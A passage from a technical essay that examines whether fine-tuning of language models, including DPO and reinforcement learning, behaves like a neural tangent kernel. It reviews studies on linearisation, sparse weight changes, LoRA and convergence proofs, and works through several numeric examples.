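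A pretrained language model's token scores don't start near zero, so multiplying them by 100 would make the policy almost deterministic before training began. Whether fine-tuning is lazy therefore depends on how far the task moves the model.

### Testing for kernel behaviour

Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights. The linearised model is

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

One test compares the tangent kernel before and after training. Another measures how far the weights moved. The most direct test compares the outputs of the linearised and the real model, either by putting the trained weights into the formula above or by training the linearised model separately. Separate training is stricter, because small errors can make the two runs diverge.

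A model with two weights shows how these tests can disagree. Suppose a score is the product f = u·v, and both weights start at 1. The gradient is (v, u), so the kernel u² + v² starts at 2. If training raises f from 1 to 2.5, both weights reach about 1.58 and the kernel reaches 5. The linearised formula gives 2.16 at the trained weights, so it predicts 77% of the actual increase. The linear prediction is fairly good even though the kernel has grown by a factor of 2.5.

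Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known tests on a language model in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Most runs used a prompt that turned the task into filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review.

They tested each task against three criteria for the kernel regime. First, a kernel method using the initial gradients had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. Second, the linearised model, evaluated at the trained weights, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Third, the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2. Twelve of the 14 tasks met the first criterion fairly consistently, and eight met all three.

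Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are loose enough that the score in the two-weight example would pass the last two, since its kernel changed by only 1.5 times its initial value.

The prompt mattered a great deal. On tasks where the kernel method trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 points without one. On TREC, a question-classification task whose prompt was just a colon, fine-tuning on 16 examples per class reached 80.3% accuracy, while the kernel method reached 56.0%. The learning rate also mattered. On a news-classification task, the kernel method did well, but the best run with the Adam optimiser used a learning rate too large for kernel behaviour.

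Malladi and colleagues also prove that very wide pretrained models can show kernel behaviour on what they call natural tasks. A task is natural if, before fine-tuning, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output goes to zero as the width grows. A wide enough model therefore already solves the task and needs little change from fine-tuning.

Standard DPO fails this condition at every width. The policy starts equal to the reference policy, so the implied reward difference between any two responses is zero and the loss is log 2, however good the model is. The derivative of the loss with respect to that difference is −1/2 for every pair. In policy gradient with whole responses as actions, the absolute values of the gradients with respect to the scores sum to the mean absolute deviation of the reward. These gradients are close to zero only when nearly all of the model's responses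 to a prompt earn the same reward, and training on that prompt then makes little progress.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), which studies larger models, reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, but mostly in magnitude. The cosine similarity between the initial and later kernel matrices can exceed 0.99, which the paper presents as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies existing features rather than learning new ones.

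However, the cosine similarity between two kernels can be high even when training has changed the kernel in important ways. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups of equal size, and the kernel equals 1 for two inputs in the same group and 0.84 for inputs in different groups. If training replaced this grouping with an unrelated one, the old and new kernels would still have a cosine similarity of 0.992. The similarity stays high because all pairs have large kernel values before and after training, even though the model can distinguish the groups only through the difference between 1 and 0.84.

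*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning does not always linearise, and adds a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights to make it do so. The KL penalty in preference-based fine-tuning is not a substitute because it limits how far the policy moves, and the weights can still move a long way in directions that hardly affect the policy on the training prompts.

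### Sparse and low-rank weight changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after fine-tuning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged in ten released models.

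| Training | Source of the responses | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Mistral 7B | Current policy | 80.8% |
| GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Current policy | 86.0% |
| DPO, Tulu 8B | Close to the policy, after supervised training | 81.4% |
| DPO without that supervised training | Unlike the policy's own | About 7% |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The model's own, filtered for quality | 91.2% |
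| Supervised, typical released models | Other sources | 6–15% |

The source of the responses explains how many weights change better than the algorithm does. Training on text the model was already likely to produce changes few weights, even if the training is supervised. The KL penalty made almost no difference, as GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. Online preference-based fine-tuning always uses the model's own responses, so its updates are probably sparse too.

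Part of this sparsity may come from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with two to three significant digits, so some of the weights that appear unchanged may have moved too little to change the stored value. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size can move by 0.00005 and still round to the same value.

In the kernel theorems, each neuron moves very little, and the combined effect comes from many neurons moving together. Sparse changes differ from this less than they seem to. If a million weights move a total Euclidean distance of 1, spread evenly, each moves 0.001. If only a fifth of them move, each moves about 0.0022. Linearity depends on whether the gradients stay the same, which can't be determined from the share of weights that moved.

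The rank of the change is just as ambiguous. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to individual weight matrices had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Full rank could support the kernel picture, because a change spread over many directions can have less effect on any one feature vector. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one change of total size 1 can alter a feature vector of length 1 by a full unit. A change of the same size spread evenly over all directions alters any such vector by only about 0.016. But rank counts every direction with a nonzero change, however tiny, so a large rank-one change plus a little noise also has full rank.

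Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict the change to a weight matrix W by freezing W and adding a low-rank product B·A, where A usually starts random and B starts at zero. At initialization, the gradient for A is zero, and the gradient for B is the full gradient multiplied by Aᵀ. This multiplication is a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products, so the tangent kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning if the rank is large enough. For a single matrix, the error is of order one over the square root of the rank, or about 25% at rank 16, although errors from different layers partly cancel.

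Malladi and colleagues use this argument, with A and B swapped, to explain why LoRA can match full fine-tuning, but only for tasks where full fine-tuning already shows kernel behaviour. Once B moves away from zero, A also gets a gradient, and the output depends on a product of trained weights, as in the example with u and v. Good results from LoRA therefore show that a low-rank change is enough for the task, but not whether the features stayed fixed.

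Fine-tuning that changes few parameters is weak evidence that the updates are small. Apart from that, neither sparsity nor low rank is evidence for or against the kernel regime without a measurement of how much the gradients change.

### DPO as maximum-margin classification

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use the kernel picture to explain why DPO changes so few weights. For each pair of responses, define the feature vector

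Φ = β·( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ),

with the gradients taken at the initial weights. If the model is linear in its weights, the implied reward difference for the pair is Φ·Δθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights. The DPO loss then becomes ordinary logistic regression:

L = Σ log(1 + exp(−Φ·Δθ)).

They assume that the data are separable, meaning that some Δθ makes Φ·Δθ positive for every pair. A known theorem on logistic regression then implies that the direction of Δθ converges to the one with the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest value of Φ·Δθ over all pairs when the length of Δθ is fixed. Only the pairs with that smallest value, called support pairs, determine this direction.

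Separability is plausible for a fixed dataset with far fewer pairs than weights. It fails if the same two responses appear with both possible labels, since Φ·Δθ and −Φ·Δθ cannot both be positive. This will eventually happen if people compare the same two responses repeatedly and prefer one of them 73% of the time. Logistic regression then has a finite optimum, where the implied reward difference is 1, the correct value for a 73% preference rate.

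The assumption also conflicts with the linearisation. When the data are separable, a larger Δθ in the right direction always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound, roughly like the logarithm of training time. The theorem describes the direction of training as the weights move infinitely far from their starting point, but the linear approximation holds only near that point. Actual DPO runs usually stop after a few passes through the data.

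Sasaki and Sato's experiments showed some of the predicted concentration on hard pairs. They trained on 1,000 pairs and added up the weight that the DPO gradient gave each one. After one epoch, the top 10% of pairs had about 11% of the total weight. After three epochs, that share was 52% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-2 models took 1,000 epochs to reach 40 to 44%.

They also found that more than 90% of the entries of a typical DPO feature vector were near zero, compared with 4 to 20% for supervised training. They attribute this to cancellation, because the two responses often share their opening words, which have identical gradients. But their theorem relies on assuming that Φ is sparse, which they do not derive from the architecture.

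Even with this assumption, the theorem explains little of the sparsity in the weights. It limits the share of weights that change to at most the number of support pairs times the share of nonzero entries in each feature vector. For GPT-2 Small trained on 100 pairs, there are at most 14 support pairs, and in a separate measurement, about 8.7% of feature entries were not near zero. The product is 122%, so the theorem doesn't restrict how many weights can change. For GPT-2 Medium, the figures are 11 pairs and 5.2%, so up to 57% of the weights could change. Cancellation between two responses also cannot explain why PPO, or supervised training on the model's own responses, leaves most weights unchanged.

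One of Sasaki and Sato's calculations provides an indirect check on the linearised model, though they don't compare it with the trained model directly. They multiplied the weight change from training on the 100 pairs by the initial feature vectors. Their bound requires the result to be positive for every pair, which means that the linearised model at the trained weights ranks all 100 pairs correctly. The check doesn't measure the size of the changes, which were very large. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses grew from 11.7 after the first epoch to 128.6 after 1,000. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linearisation may not hold throughout the training of large models.

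### A kernel for each reinforcement-learning update

A kernel can describe a single update even if it changes later. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) uses the kernel this way, expanding the change in log-probabilities after one policy-gradient step and recalculating the kernel at the current weights at each step. The error per step is of order η²·‖∇J‖², where η is the step size.

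A language model turns the text so far into a feature vector φ and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the token scores. Tomihari splits the kernel into a part that describes the effect of changing the output matrix and a part that comes from changes in the layers below. The first part is the inner product φ·φ′ of the feature vectors for two pieces of text.

The measured feature vectors often pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, although the lowest value for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.04. When φ·φ′ is positive and a response earns a positive reward, the φ·φ′ part of the update raises a sampled token's log-probability more than any other token's, even after unrelated text. Tomihari argues that this makes the model more confident in what it already tends to say.

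The argument is incomplete because it considers one sampled token at a time. If every response earned the same positive reward, the increases when the model samples a token would, on average, exactly cancel the decreases when it samples others. A systematic rise in confidence must therefore come from differences in reward or from sampling noise.

In the experiments, the entropy of the first token fell steadily as Pythia-2.8B was trained with GRPO, and the responses became less diverse. This matches the prediction, but maximising a reward tends to concentrate a policy in any case, so the result doesn't distinguish the kernel explanation from others.

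In another experiment, more directly relevant to the theorems, Tomihari found that training the output matrix alone barely raised the reward, while training all the layers raised it substantially. Wu and colleagues cited last-layer fine-tuning in defence of their log-linear assumption, but it achieved little, at least in this experiment. Tomihari also found that the output matrix covered its total distance faster than the other layers covered theirs, but did not test whether the kernel stayed stable over the run.

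### From one update to a global guarantee

The two-weight example shows that predicting each update accurately is not enough to establish that training stays in the kernel regime. With small steps, the current kernel accurately predicts every change in u·v, and halving the step size roughly halves the total error over the run. But by the end of the run the initial kernel is too small by a factor of 2.5, and smaller steps don't help.

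A global convergence proof in the kernel regime requires the initial kernel to remain a good approximation until training ends. In supervised learning, for instance, the convergence rate depends on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. If the initial and later kernels have a cosine similarity of 0.99, they still differ by about 14% of their norm after being scaled to the same norm, and the smallest eigenvalue is often a much smaller fraction of the norm. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero.

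*ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses which pairs of responses people should compare by looking for pairs whose gradients differ most from those of earlier pairs. It recomputes the gradients from the current model in every round, but the theorem behind it bounds the error for a fully connected network in the kernel regime, where gradients stay close to their initial values. The theorem's error terms shrink with the width m roughly as m^(−1/6), so reducing them tenfold requires about a million times the width.

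They would need two results to extend the theorem to transformers. The first is that the kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit. They treat this as established, although the work they cite concerns random initial weights. The second is that the trained model's predictions converge to those of the Gaussian process defined by the kernel, which they say nobody has proved for transformers in general.

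In online training, the data change as the policy improves. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, prove that in the infinite-width limit the kernel stays constant over any fixed training time, even as batches and learning targets change. The proof assumes that the accumulated training error remains finite. The constant kernel gives an exact formula for the learned values after each batch.

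The result covers Q-learning, which learns the values of actions, in deterministic environments. It doesn't cover policy gradient, and it doesn't establish how wide a network must be for a long run. In the experiments, an agent must find a key and open a door in an 8 × 8 grid world. The training error jumped when new data arrived, then quickly fell back to near zero. But the experiments used the formula instead of a network, so they don't show whether a real network would behave the same way.

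### Starting from a pretrained model

The kernel theorems for neural policies also assume random initial weights. The kernel is then an average over many nearly independent neurons, so it approaches a known limit as the network gets wider. Theorists can prove things about that limit, for example that its smallest eigenvalue is positive. Pretraining makes neurons depend on one another and on the training text, so this averaging argument no longer applies.

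Pretraining can also help, because the weights have less far to move if the features already suit the task. Malladi and colleagues capture this with their notion of a natural task. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) claims to prove that the kernel stays stable from a pretrained start for wide enough networks, including transformer decoders. Even with a stable kernel, a convergence proof for preference-based fine-tuning would still have to account for sampling from a changing policy.

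The optimiser is another difference. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight. Malladi and colleagues show that, early in training, Adam behaves as if it used only the signs of the gradients. The matching kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)).

This kernel isn't symmetric, so the usual eigenvalue argument for convergence doesn't apply. The paper also cites a result that, with large batches, no fixed kernel describes Adam in general later in training.

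A direct test for online preference-based fine-tuning would train a language model and its linearised version from the same weights, let each generate its own responses, and compare the two policies throughout the run. None of the studies here does this. Even a close match would only reduce the problem to training a log-linear policy. Plain policy gradient can still get stuck on such a policy without a KL penalty, and the known guarantees with a KL penalty require the reward to be linear in the features.
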